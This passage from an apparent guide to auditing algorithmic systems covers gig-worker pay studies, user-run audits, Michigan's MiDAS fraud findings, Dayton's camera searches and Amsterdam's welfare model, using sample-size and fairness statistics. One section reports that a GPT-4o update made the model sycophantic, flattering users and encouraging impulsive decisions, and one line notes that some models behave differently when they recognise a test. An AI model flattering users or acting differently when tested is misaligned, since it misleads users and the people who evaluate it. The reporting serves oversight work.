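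A group can get round this by deliberately looking for failures where its members suspect them. Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which users found problems that expert auditors had missed. But this kind of search can't measure how common a failure is. If members find 40 failures in 50 attempts, all aimed at a known weak spot, the system has a fault, but its failure rate in ordinary use could be tiny. Groups should keep the results of such searches separate from those of their random tests.

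Comparing two groups of people also takes more cases than most people expect. Suppose a system makes errors for 10% of one group and 15% of another. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the size they care about (the power). With error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases they need in each group is roughly:

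n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 683. A more exact version gives 686, so the group should plan for about 690 cases in each comparison group, or 1,380 in all.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
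| 10% and 15% | about 690 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. With 100 cases in each group, a test has about a one in five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%. If a provider reports that such a test "found no significant difference", the provider has shown very little. Matched pairs like those in the chatbot example can reduce the number of cases needed, because each message serves as its own comparison.

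### Shipt's shoppers and Uber's drivers

Workers on delivery apps can't send test orders to the software that sets their pay, but they have records of what they earned. Until 2020, Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by Target, paid its delivery workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, before tips. That spring it began testing a formula that also included factors such as mileage and shopping time. Shipt called the formula fairer but did not publish it. Many workers suspected they were earning less, but none could check the company's claim alone.

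*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how gig workers who shopped through an app investigated a change to their pay formula. The app let shoppers see past orders but not export them, so organisers collected screenshots and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. This took hours, so Dan Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a program that read the screenshots automatically. Shoppers sent the screenshots by text message, which organisers preferred to a website because many gig workers have no computer. Each shopper then learned their average pay and how it compared with what the old formula would have paid.

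By October 2020, 201 shoppers had sent in 5,684 orders. The program sometimes misread a figure, reading $16 as $6, for example. The researchers removed records that didn't add up, very large orders, and shoppers with fewer than ten orders, leaving 5,271 orders from 140 people. They then calculated what the old formula would have paid for each order. For one order worth $187.55, Shipt paid $14.00, and the old formula would have paid $19.07.

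On average, Shipt shoppers earned 57 cents more per order under the new formula than they would have under the old one. That average alone would have supported the company's account of the change, but 41% of shoppers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people earned less week after week.

The 41% figure may not hold for all shoppers, because the 140 in the study were volunteers from a workforce of around 200,000. If they had been a random sample, the interval would run from about 33% to 49%. But if shoppers whose pay fell were twice as likely to take part as the rest, the true share would be about 26%. The campaign's own report, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, gives the same 41% from a larger set of 213 shoppers, but they volunteered too. The study is still solid evidence that pay fell for nearly 60 people, because the researchers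 compared each payment with a published formula. Those pay cuts are enough to contradict any suggestion that the change was good for everyone.

The study is less reliable on hourly pay. It estimated that 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage before tips, but it counted all the time between the first and last delivery of the day as work, including breaks and any jobs for other apps.

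*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used records from 258 Uber drivers in Britain, who exercised their right to a copy of their personal data through the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. They particularly wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept, because Uber had stopped showing them what passengers paid. In 2023 Uber had also introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

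Uber's median cut rose from 25% to 29%, and the company took more than half the fare on some trips. Uber said that its cut had stayed at about 25%, which matches the mean, but very low or even negative cuts on other trips kept the mean down. Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

This result is weaker evidence of cause than the Shipt result. Nobody can calculate what the old system would have paid a driver for the same hour in 2023, since the number of passengers and drivers also changed. Binns and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. Their sample also consisted of volunteers from among the country's roughly 100,000 drivers.

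The Uber study also shows why a group should check official data against its members' own records. In February 2022 the field labelled "original fare" stopped containing the passenger's fare, and it didn't contain it again until a year later. The researchers noticed and left that year out when they calculated Uber's cut. An analyst who missed this could easily have reported a large change in Uber's share when only the contents of the field had changed.

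### Looking after donated data

Pay records and conversations can reveal a person's income, movements or health, so a group needs rules for handling them before it starts collecting them. The Uber researchers kept the raw files on a laptop that only one senior member of Worker Info Exchange could use, and worked from copies without names or email addresses. Shipt's shoppers could download the data the program extracted from their screenshots, and organisers needed a password that changed daily to get combined figures.

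A group should also collect all the data it needs the first time. Nearly half of the Shipt shoppers sent all their screenshots on a single day, so a group may not be able to go back for information it forgot to request. The Shipt project had asked for little besides pay and location. When the researchers tried to find out why some shoppers lost money and others gained, location didn't explain the difference, and they had no other data to test.

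Companies can make donation easier. In 2025 Shipt settled Minnesota's allegations that it had misclassified its workers. The settlement requires Shipt to keep accurate earnings records for three years, give shoppers their weekly pay records on request and not retaliate against those who complain about working conditions (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison reaches settlement with Shipt over allegations of misclassification*, 2025). A group negotiating with any platform could ask for the same terms.

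### Audits run by users

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes IndieLabel, a tool built by Stanford researchers to help users audit AI systems. They tested it on Perspective API, software that news publishers used to find "toxic" comments. A person would normally have to read thousands of comments to judge such a system, but IndieLabel needs only about 20 ratings from each user.

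The user rates the 20 comments on a five-point scale. IndieLabel compares these ratings with those of the many people who rated comments for Perspective's training data, then predicts how the user would rate the rest. The user can then pick a topic, see where Perspective's ratings probably differ from their own, look at examples and write a report to the developer. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) says an audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

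Seventeen people without technical training tested Perspective, a system that scores online comments for toxicity. They found problems that experts had already reported, and others that experts had rarely raised. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate, and it wrongly flagged slurs that minority communities had reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case.

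An IndieLabel chart can help users find faults, but they can't use it to count them, because most of its ratings are predictions. If the tool predicts a user's ratings wrongly, the chart can show a disagreement that doesn't exist. The user should read and rate the actual comments before reporting a problem.

The workshops in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held in late 2025, tested how well people notice faults. The researchers built a search engine for Wikipedia articles and invited 21 people to audit it. For the query "famous doctor", a simple keyword method gave poor results, while a newer method based on a language model got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance. Participants also preferred the newer method, but noticed that most of the doctors it returned were European men, which the relevance score does not measure.

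The researchers then planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an article about a woman named Helen Keaney. This lifted the article from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Although the screen showed only five results, participants accepted them until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. The researchers think the system's earlier success had made people less critical. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of trust from that of tiredness or not knowing what to look for.

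A group can use planted faults to check its own work. Suppose an organiser slips 20 bad replies in among those from the chatbot test, and the scorers catch 12 of them. They are catching about 60% of faults, so if they also found 30 real ones, the true number is probably nearer 50. The estimate works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

In the chatbot test, members invent the messages. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) instead collected conversations that people had for their own purposes. Over two weeks, 26 American college students used ChatGPT as usual and reported conversations they thought worth discussing. They used a small browser add-on to answer questions about what they had wanted, how the conversation had gone and how satisfied they were. They could delete their reports at any time.

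Students sent 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but two researchers read every conversation along with the student's comments, first separately and then together, and found that 45 conversations, about 23%, had failed in some way. A provider that relies on star ratings would miss these failures. One student, for example, rated a conversation 4 out of 5 despite estimating that ChatGPT had been wrong about 10% of the time.

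In 15 of the failed conversations, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Conversations in which the student sent a follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. This is probably because people write again when the first answer is no good, not because follow-up questions cause failures.

The 23% covers only conversations students chose to report, so the rate across all their conversations could be well above or below it. It also leaves out mistakes nobody noticed, since the researchers counted a failure only if the student had signalled one. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, and comparing the two failure rates. A community that depends on a health chatbot could do this and ask a nurse to check the random sample. The nurse would also catch confident wrong answers that satisfied the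 patient.

The Eticas Foundation, which works on algorithm auditing, objects that individual users may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. These projects partly support this objection. Researchers built the tools and ran the analysis in all of them, and as of 2022 no group of workers had used the Shipt program without researchers. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* calls expertise a major barrier, although it promotes the tool to the public. But the projects also suggest a sensible division of labour, since shoppers, drivers and commenters supplied the questions and the evidence, and needed a statistician or programmer for a limited time.

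### What outside tests leave open

Even a careful count doesn't show what caused the results. The chatbot test would show that imperfect English leads to worse advice, but not whether the fault lies in the model, the operator's instructions or a filter. Auditors disagree about whether they need to know the cause. An oversight group can usually leave the diagnosis to the provider, as long as the group can rerun the test after the repair.

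Personalised systems need an extra check because two people may see different search results or job adverts due to their age, location, past clicks or chance. A group that wants to know whether a site treats men and women differently should first set up two identical accounts and compare them. If 30% of the adverts differ between identical accounts, a 35% difference between a man's account and a woman's is very weak evidence that the site treats them differently. New test accounts also lack the history that shapes what real users see, so it helps to ask some members to run the same searches on their own accounts at the same time.

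The provider can change the system at any time, so the group should date each result and rerun a fixed set of cases every month or after each known update. It should publish only some of the cases, so that the developer can't prepare for the rest. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the cases should look like ordinary messages.

Rules against testing can be harder to deal with than the statistics. A company's terms of service may forbid automated queries, false accounts or copying data from its site. Uber bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid, which had been one of the few ways drivers could work out the company's cut on a trip. Breaking such rules is riskiest for the people who depend on the system most, because a driver whose account is closed loses that income. A group should read the terms with a lawyer before it starts and ask the operator for written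 permission to test. If the operator refuses, members can still pool records they have a legal right to obtain, as the Uber drivers did.

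## Auditing the system in operation

An operational audit begins with the decisions that a system and its staff have already made about real people. The operator holds most of the records, so the group needs a right to inspect them or good answers to its document requests. Members without technical training can do much of the work, which is largely reading case files, counting results and asking why a number has changed.

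### What to examine, and in what order

The group first examines the outcomes of real decisions, because they show whether the system harms anyone. It takes a random sample of flagged cases, and someone who had no part in the original decisions works out what should have happened in each. Next, the group examines cases the system did not flag, since the operator has probably never looked at them. It then checks how often staff overrule the system and how appeals turn out, to learn whether the operator catches its own mistakes.

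Access logs record who looked up what, when and for what stated reason. An audit of a benefits model can leave them until later, but an audit of a camera network should examine them first, because the main danger there is improper searches of the data. The group can review version changes last, since they mostly help explain shifts in the other figures, but it should record the date of every change from the beginning.

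| Record | What to work out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of flagged cases | Share of flags that a fresh review confirms | Penalties imposed on the flag alone |
| Unflagged cases | Number of faults the system missed | The operator has never checked any |
| Staff decisions | How often staff overrule the system | Almost never |
| Appeals | Share that succeed, and share of people who appeal | Most succeed, or hardly anyone appeals |
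| Access logs | Who searched, and why | Vague reasons, or repeated searches for one person |
| Version history | Date and purpose of each change | Complaints jump soon after a change |

### Faults among the unflagged cases

Suppose a screen flags 100 of 1,000 cases and staff confirm a fault in 60 of them. The operator can truthfully report that 60% of the flags are right, but it doesn't know what share of all faults the screen catches, because nobody has checked the other 900 cases. The screen catches every fault if those cases contain none, but only one in five if they contain 240.

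To find out, the operator picks 90 of the 900 at random and checks them as thoroughly as it checks flagged cases. If it finds three faults, or one in 30, that suggests about 30 missed faults among the 900 and a catch rate of 60 out of 90, or two thirds. An estimate based on three cases is very rough. The 95% interval runs from about 6 missed faults to 85, so the true catch rate could be from 41% to 91%. Checking 300 unflagged cases and finding ten faults would give the same estimate of 30, with an interval of roughly 15 to 55 and a catch rate between 52% and 80%.

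Even the small sample can disprove an exaggerated claim. If the provider's claim that the screen catches 95% of faults were true, the 900 would contain only about three missed faults. A sample of one case in ten would include all three only about once in 1,000 tries, so finding three in the sample would be strong evidence against the claim.

The sample has to be random, because staff who choose cases that look suspicious will overestimate how common faults are. Mixing the 90 files with some flagged ones and removing the scores also helps, because reviewers then don't know which are which. The check scrutinizes 90 people without any reason to suspect them, so the operator should use records it already holds where possible and keep paying their benefits during the check.

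Some operators skip this step. DWP, for example, makes no random enquiries, so it has no direct way to count the frauds that its Advances model misses. Skipping the step can also affect later versions of a model. If the operator retrains only on cases that the model flagged, the new version can't learn from the faults that the old one missed.

### A rule for noticing change

A single audit describes the system on one date. To notice when the system gets worse, a group can track one figure every month, such as the number of decisions that are overturned.

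Suppose an office makes 250 decisions a month and normally has 4% of them overturned. The group should expect 10 a month, but chance alone will produce 7 in some months and 14 in others. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, here √(250 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 3.1. A common rule in factories is to investigate anything more than three standard deviations above the expected number. That threshold is 10 + 9.3 = 19.3, so the group would investigate any month with 20 or more overturned decisions. If the overturn rate were still 4%, a month like that would occur about once in 30 years.

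The rule is slow to detect smaller changes. If the true rate doubled to 8%, the count would have a slightly better than even chance of reaching 20 in any given month. If the rate rose to 6%, the chance would be about one in eight. The group could therefore also investigate when the count reaches 15 in two consecutive months, which would happen in fewer than one pair of months in 100 if the rate had not changed.

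The limit depends on the number of decisions. With 500 a month, 20 overturned decisions would be normal and the limit would be 34. The group should also count each overturned decision in the month the office made it. Otherwise a backlog of appeals could hide a bad month until long afterwards.

An alarm means only that something has probably changed. The operator may have installed a new version, or a new adviser at the law centre may be helping more people appeal. An unusually low count also deserves attention. Two or fewer overturned decisions would be about as rare as 20 or more, and might mean the office has improved or its letters no longer reach people.

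### Michigan's fraud accusations

Letters that went astray contributed to the problems with MiDAS, a system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. When a claim didn't match an employer's wage records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. MiDAS classified claimants as having committed intentional fraud if they didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when claimants indicated that they had made an honest mistake.

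The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, it took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

The appeals were a clear warning. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to the state Auditor General's report, described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Penalties and interest in a state fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). MiDAS didn't exist for the first part of that period, but an increase that large should have prompted someone to review a few hundred case files.

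A group that studied only appeals would also have missed most of the people affected. Of roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period, only 4,955 (about 7%) ended in an appeal. One plaintiff said she never received her notices, which had gone to an old address. Another had stopped reading the messages in her online account because she no longer claimed benefits.

The state later reviewed the accusations in several rounds, with very different results. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers for the first round. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gives an interim figure in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and the final numbers in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

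| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First round, late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Early 2017 | Part of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Final count, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Across both groups in the final count, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. An estimate from the first round alone would have been much too high, and one from the early 2017 cases much too low. A random sample of 400 cases would probably have come within 5 percentage points of that figure, and the agency could have checked that many in 2014.

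The agency says that most of the 70% whose fraud findings were reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS couldn't judge intent, so it treated a misreported wage like a deliberate lie. An auditor should record separately whether someone was overpaid and whether they meant to deceive. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, although it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

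The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and refunded more than $20.8 million after the reviews. In January 2024, a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in a separate lawsuit, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people shared the settlement.

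### Do staff correct the machine?

Operators often answer complaints about software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Michigan's figures give this some support, since the agency reversed 85% of the findings that the computer made alone and 44% of those that an investigator had also handled. Even so, many findings were wrong despite an investigator's involvement. The investigators may also have helped less than the gap suggests, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random and their cases may have been stronger from the start.

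Staff who review cases could apply the same rules as the computer. Under a rule that an unanswered questionnaire means fraud, even a careful employee makes the same mistake as the software. A reviewer can do better only with the authority to depart from the rule and the time to gather new facts, for example by phoning the claimant. From August 2015, Michigan's staff decided every fraud case themselves and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

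That didn't make the agency's decisions reliable in general. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they heard. That figure covers every kind of decision, but only those that somebody contested.

Office procedure can also discourage staff from disagreeing with the system. CSG, a consulting company that advised Michigan, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But under its plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with a proposed decision. Examiners with many cases to finish will tend to agree, because it takes less work. A group should look for rules like this in the staff manual, and ask whether the office sets targets for the number of cases closed.

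Logs can show whether anyone reviewed a case. The agency's witness in the federal lawsuit said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one plaintiff. But the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, appeared next to each change in the file, and the changes had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. When a person did make the decisions, logs can show how quickly they worked. An employee who closes 300 cases in an eight-hour day averages 96 seconds on each.

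The rate at which staff overrule a system means little by itself. A rate of 2% could result from excellent software or from staff too exhausted to check it. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 flags were wrong. If a fresh review established this, auditors could count how many of those 40 people staff had cleared. Clearing 36 would mean staff were correcting most of the system's errors, while clearing four would mean they were passing nearly all of them on.

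A better test is to hide the system's recommendation from a randomly chosen half of the staff for a few months. A fresh review of both groups' decisions would show whether the recommendation improves staff judgment or leads them to repeat the system's errors. The operator can also plant a few cases with known mistakes, as the researchers did in the search-engine workshops, to see whether staff who have come to trust the system still notice the mistakes.

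### Dayton's camera searches

Dayton, Ohio, had sensible rules for sharing data from its Flock licence plate readers. According to the Dayton Police Department's *ALPR Impact Report* (2022), an outside agency that wanted the data would first sign a statement that it would not use it for immigration enforcement. A senior officer would then have to approve the agency, and the police would notify the city commission.

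On 1 May 2026 the police chief admitted that the department had not fully carried out any of these three safeguards. Outside agencies had made about 7,100 search requests that cited immigration-related purposes, which city policy prohibited. WYSU's *Dayton suspends automated license plate readers after 'egregious' data sharing violations* (2026) reports that the chief called it "user error" and blamed a former commander. K99.1 FM's *Dayton hires outside law firm to investigate Flock camera misuse* (2026) reports that the searches were not specific to Dayton and that police can't confirm whether any returned Dayton's data. So the requests prove that the safeguards failed, but not that immigration officers tracked 7,100 Dayton drivers.

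An oversight group could have found the problem without reading any searches, by asking for the list of agencies with access and the signed statement from each. Apparently nobody compared the two until October 2025, when a new major took charge and noticed far more sharing than expected. The department stopped sharing outside Ohio in November. In January 2026 the police and the commission discussed adding 27 cameras, and the police assured worried residents that the contract barred immigration searches. The commission did not learn of the violations until May.

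WVXU's *Dayton mayor, commissioner say Flock data violation isn't 'isolated failure'* reports that the mayor and a commissioner then demanded every audit log since the 2020 pilot. The city set aside $30,000 for an audit, according to Fortune (2026), and in November it still had not finished hiring a law firm to investigate. A group should ask to receive the logs directly, on fixed dates, so that it doesn't depend on the department to report its own mistakes.

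Logs of this kind can be enormous. WHIO's *Community voices frustrations amid Flock camera data sharing investigation* quotes Dayton's city manager as saying that officials had gone through hundreds of thousands of records. Filtering the whole log by agency and stated reason, then reading the matches, is a better way to find rare misuse than reading a random sample. WVXU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports that police in Columbus, Ohio, found about 15,000 immigration-related searches among 19.6 million. A random sample of 300 entries from that log would have only about a one in five chance of including any of them.

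Columbus called such searches "relatively infrequent" because they made up less than 1% of the total, but there were still about 15 a day. The count relies on the reason each officer typed, so it misses searches for immigrants where the officer wrote only "investigation".

Sorting the log by user can expose misuse by insiders. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *Former Reynoldsburg Police officers made dozens of personal searches on surveillance cameras* that two former officers in Reynoldsburg, another Ohio city, may have made as many as 100 personal searches. An officer who looks up the same car every few days with no case number should have to explain why.

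WHIO's *Flock updates safeguards after reports of improper use of cameras* (2026) describes how Flock introduced mandatory audit assistance and shorter data retention after reports of such abuse. Deleting images sooner protects drivers but leaves less evidence for an audit. Dayton deletes most images after 30 days, so nobody can rerun a search from 2024 to see what it would have found. A group should ask the operator to delete images quickly but keep the search logs for several years.

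### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got past the company's checks. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. By 27 April, two days of monitoring, including user feedback, had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed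 the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it also used such ratings to judge trials. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether people are pleased. Star ratings from the college students who reported their ChatGPT conversations hid failures in the same way.

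OpenAI also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. It now believes that together they weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. An operator should therefore test the finished version, even if it has already tested each change separately.

The testers' unease was the best evidence available before launch, though cancelling an update whenever somebody dislikes its tone would be impractical. A reasonable rule is to delay the launch until someone has turned a vague objection into a test. The testers could have given the old and new versions the same 100 bad plans and counted how many each version approved. A group can ask the operator to write down every such objection and the operator's reply before launch, so that there is a record to check if complaints follow.

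OpenAI promised to let concerns like these block a launch even when the numbers look good, to invite some users to test updates early, and to announce even subtle changes. It had not properly announced this update because it expected people to notice little difference. A health service that runs a chatbot on someone else's model needs such notices to connect a run of strange answers to a new version.

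OpenAI began to withdraw its update four days after starting to release it, whereas Michigan took 22 months to switch off automatic fraud findings. OpenAI was monitoring live use and had an earlier version ready. Its users could also see the flattery and compare their experiences, while a claimant in Michigan saw only the accusation against them and had no easy way to learn about the thousands of others.

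### Questions the records can't answer

Auditors can't recover information that nobody kept. The Danish welfare agency overwrites its records of high-risk cases, so it could not produce last year's list even under a court order. Records also leave out people who gave up before applying, and an oversight group can learn about them only by asking at places like advice centres.

Outcome records may show a pattern of errors without showing its cause. One of the Danish models, called Really Single, predicts a person's relationship status to detect fraud in payments to single people. Amnesty feared that it would unfairly flag large households where several generations live together. Good outcome records could have shown whether this happened, but the design documents showed that housing information weighed heavily in the prediction, GIJN reports. Amnesty had only the documents, so it could explain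 how the harm might arise but not measure it.

An operator's records also cannot establish whether another system, or none, would do better. A deputy police chief in Columbus says the plate readers helped with about 60% of the previous year's homicides, and considers it "beyond dispute" that police would solve fewer crimes without them. He may be right, but the records show only that detectives used the cameras, and they might have solved some of those cases anyway.

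Dayton's figures from its 2020 camera pilot show how hard it is to tell what a system adds. Recorded crime in Twin Towers, one of the pilot neighbourhoods, fell by 43% between 2018 and 2020, but it had already fallen by 20% in 2019, before the pilot. In Walnut Hills, which also had cameras, crime rose from 199 offences in 2019 to 210 in 2020. To measure a system's effect, an operator has to run it alongside an alternative on similar cases, as a city can do in a live pilot like Amsterdam's.

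## A worked example: Amsterdam's screening of welfare applications

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city piloted it on real applicants in 2023 and dropped it that November. Unusually, the city gave reporters both the model and its test results, so outsiders can see what conclusions the evidence at each stage could support.

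In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends the doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, says that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to do this initial screening in place of the caseworker, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

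A flag could not lead directly to a refusal. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third, from another department, would decide. Even so, a flag could start an intrusive inquiry and delay money the applicant needed.

### The model and its training data

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnic origin. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a contribution for each input and adds them up. Staff could therefore see which inputs had raised a score, which was much harder with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

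As with DWP's Advances model, leaving nationality out of Amsterdam's model did not guarantee that it would treat nationalities alike. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns developers of this.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in the caseworkers' judgments. The city admitted that the labels on these cases were open to interpretation.

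These cases were also a poor sample of applicants, because staff had already singled them out. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half had the label "worth investigating", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data overestimates how common problems are, so it gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high.

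If the scores are accurate for the training data, then of 100 training cases that score exactly 0.56, 56 are worth investigating and 44 are not. Suppose that half of all the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of real applications are. Cases worth investigating are then 0.14 times as common among real applications as in training (7 ÷ 50), and the rest are 1.86 times as common (93 ÷ 50). The 56 cases become about 8, and the 44 become about 82. A score of 0.56 would then mean about a 9% chance that an application is worth investigating, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with a chance above 56%.

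This calculation is rough because it assumes that each kind of case looks the same in both sets of data and that staff had been flagging about the right number of people. Still, an oversight group could have raised the problem before the pilot, without seeing the model, by asking what share of the training cases had the label and what share of applications staff normally flagged.

### The Participation Council's objection

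In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said the council wanted to know whether the model would be to their advantage or disadvantage. Two more meetings didn't persuade the council, but they led the developers to reduce the number of inputs and remove age.

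In March 2022 the Council called for an end to the project. According to the City of Amsterdam, the Council objected to inputs such as year of birth, the amount of personal data involved, and the use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the Council argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

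The 3% figure is plausible. If staff flagged 7% of applications and more than half of the investigations found nothing, then investigators found something wrong in less than 3.5% of applications. For every 1,000 applicants, the city would process the housing, income and asset details of about 970 honest people to look for 30 others. The developers could deal with the complaint about age by deleting an input, but no test of the model could show whether it was acceptable to process so many people's details to look for so few.

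When the Council wrote its letter, neither it nor the city had much evidence about whether the model would discriminate. The test that revealed the model's bias came two months later. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion in that group". Some members had distrusted the plan from the start, but their argument about proportion rested on a figure that the city could check.

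The city continued with the project. Pulitzer Center reports that the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, whose contract was worth €35,000, had all approved it. Unlike them, the Council represented the people Smart Check would score, but it could only advise, and it stopped taking part after six months.

The elected city council had even less influence at this stage. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" and had no vote.

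### Four measures of fairness

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reviewed the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

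Lighthouse Reports published rates for the original model that make it possible to work out what happened to every 1,000 people in each group.

| Per 1,000 people | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 353 | 209 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| **All flagged** | **530** | **346** |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 244 | 261 |
| Not flagged, nothing to investigate | 226 | 393 |
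| **All not flagged** | **470** | **654** |

The people in the table can't be a typical sample of applicants, because 597 of the 1,000 non-Dutch people and 470 of the 1,000 Dutch people were worth investigating. The table is useful for comparing the two groups, but not for predicting how many people the model would flag in daily use.

There are at least four reasonable ways to make that comparison:

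| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flags ÷ everyone | 53% | 35% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 33% | 40% | Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ everyone | 18% | 14% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ people with nothing to investigate | 44% | 26% | Non-Dutch |

The model treated Dutch people worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake, but it treated non-Dutch people worse by the other three measures. An honest applicant would probably care most about the false positive rate, which is the risk of a wrong flag for someone who has done nothing wrong. An investigator might prefer the false discovery rate, which shows what share of flagged applications were flagged by mistake.

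The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. This choice is defensible, but it doesn't give honest people in each group the same protection. In every 1,000 people, 403 of the non-Dutch group and 530 of the Dutch group had nothing to investigate. If the city had adjusted the model to wrongly flag exactly 150 people per 1,000 in both groups, the risk of a wrong flag for these people would be 37% in the non-Dutch group and 28% in the Dutch group.

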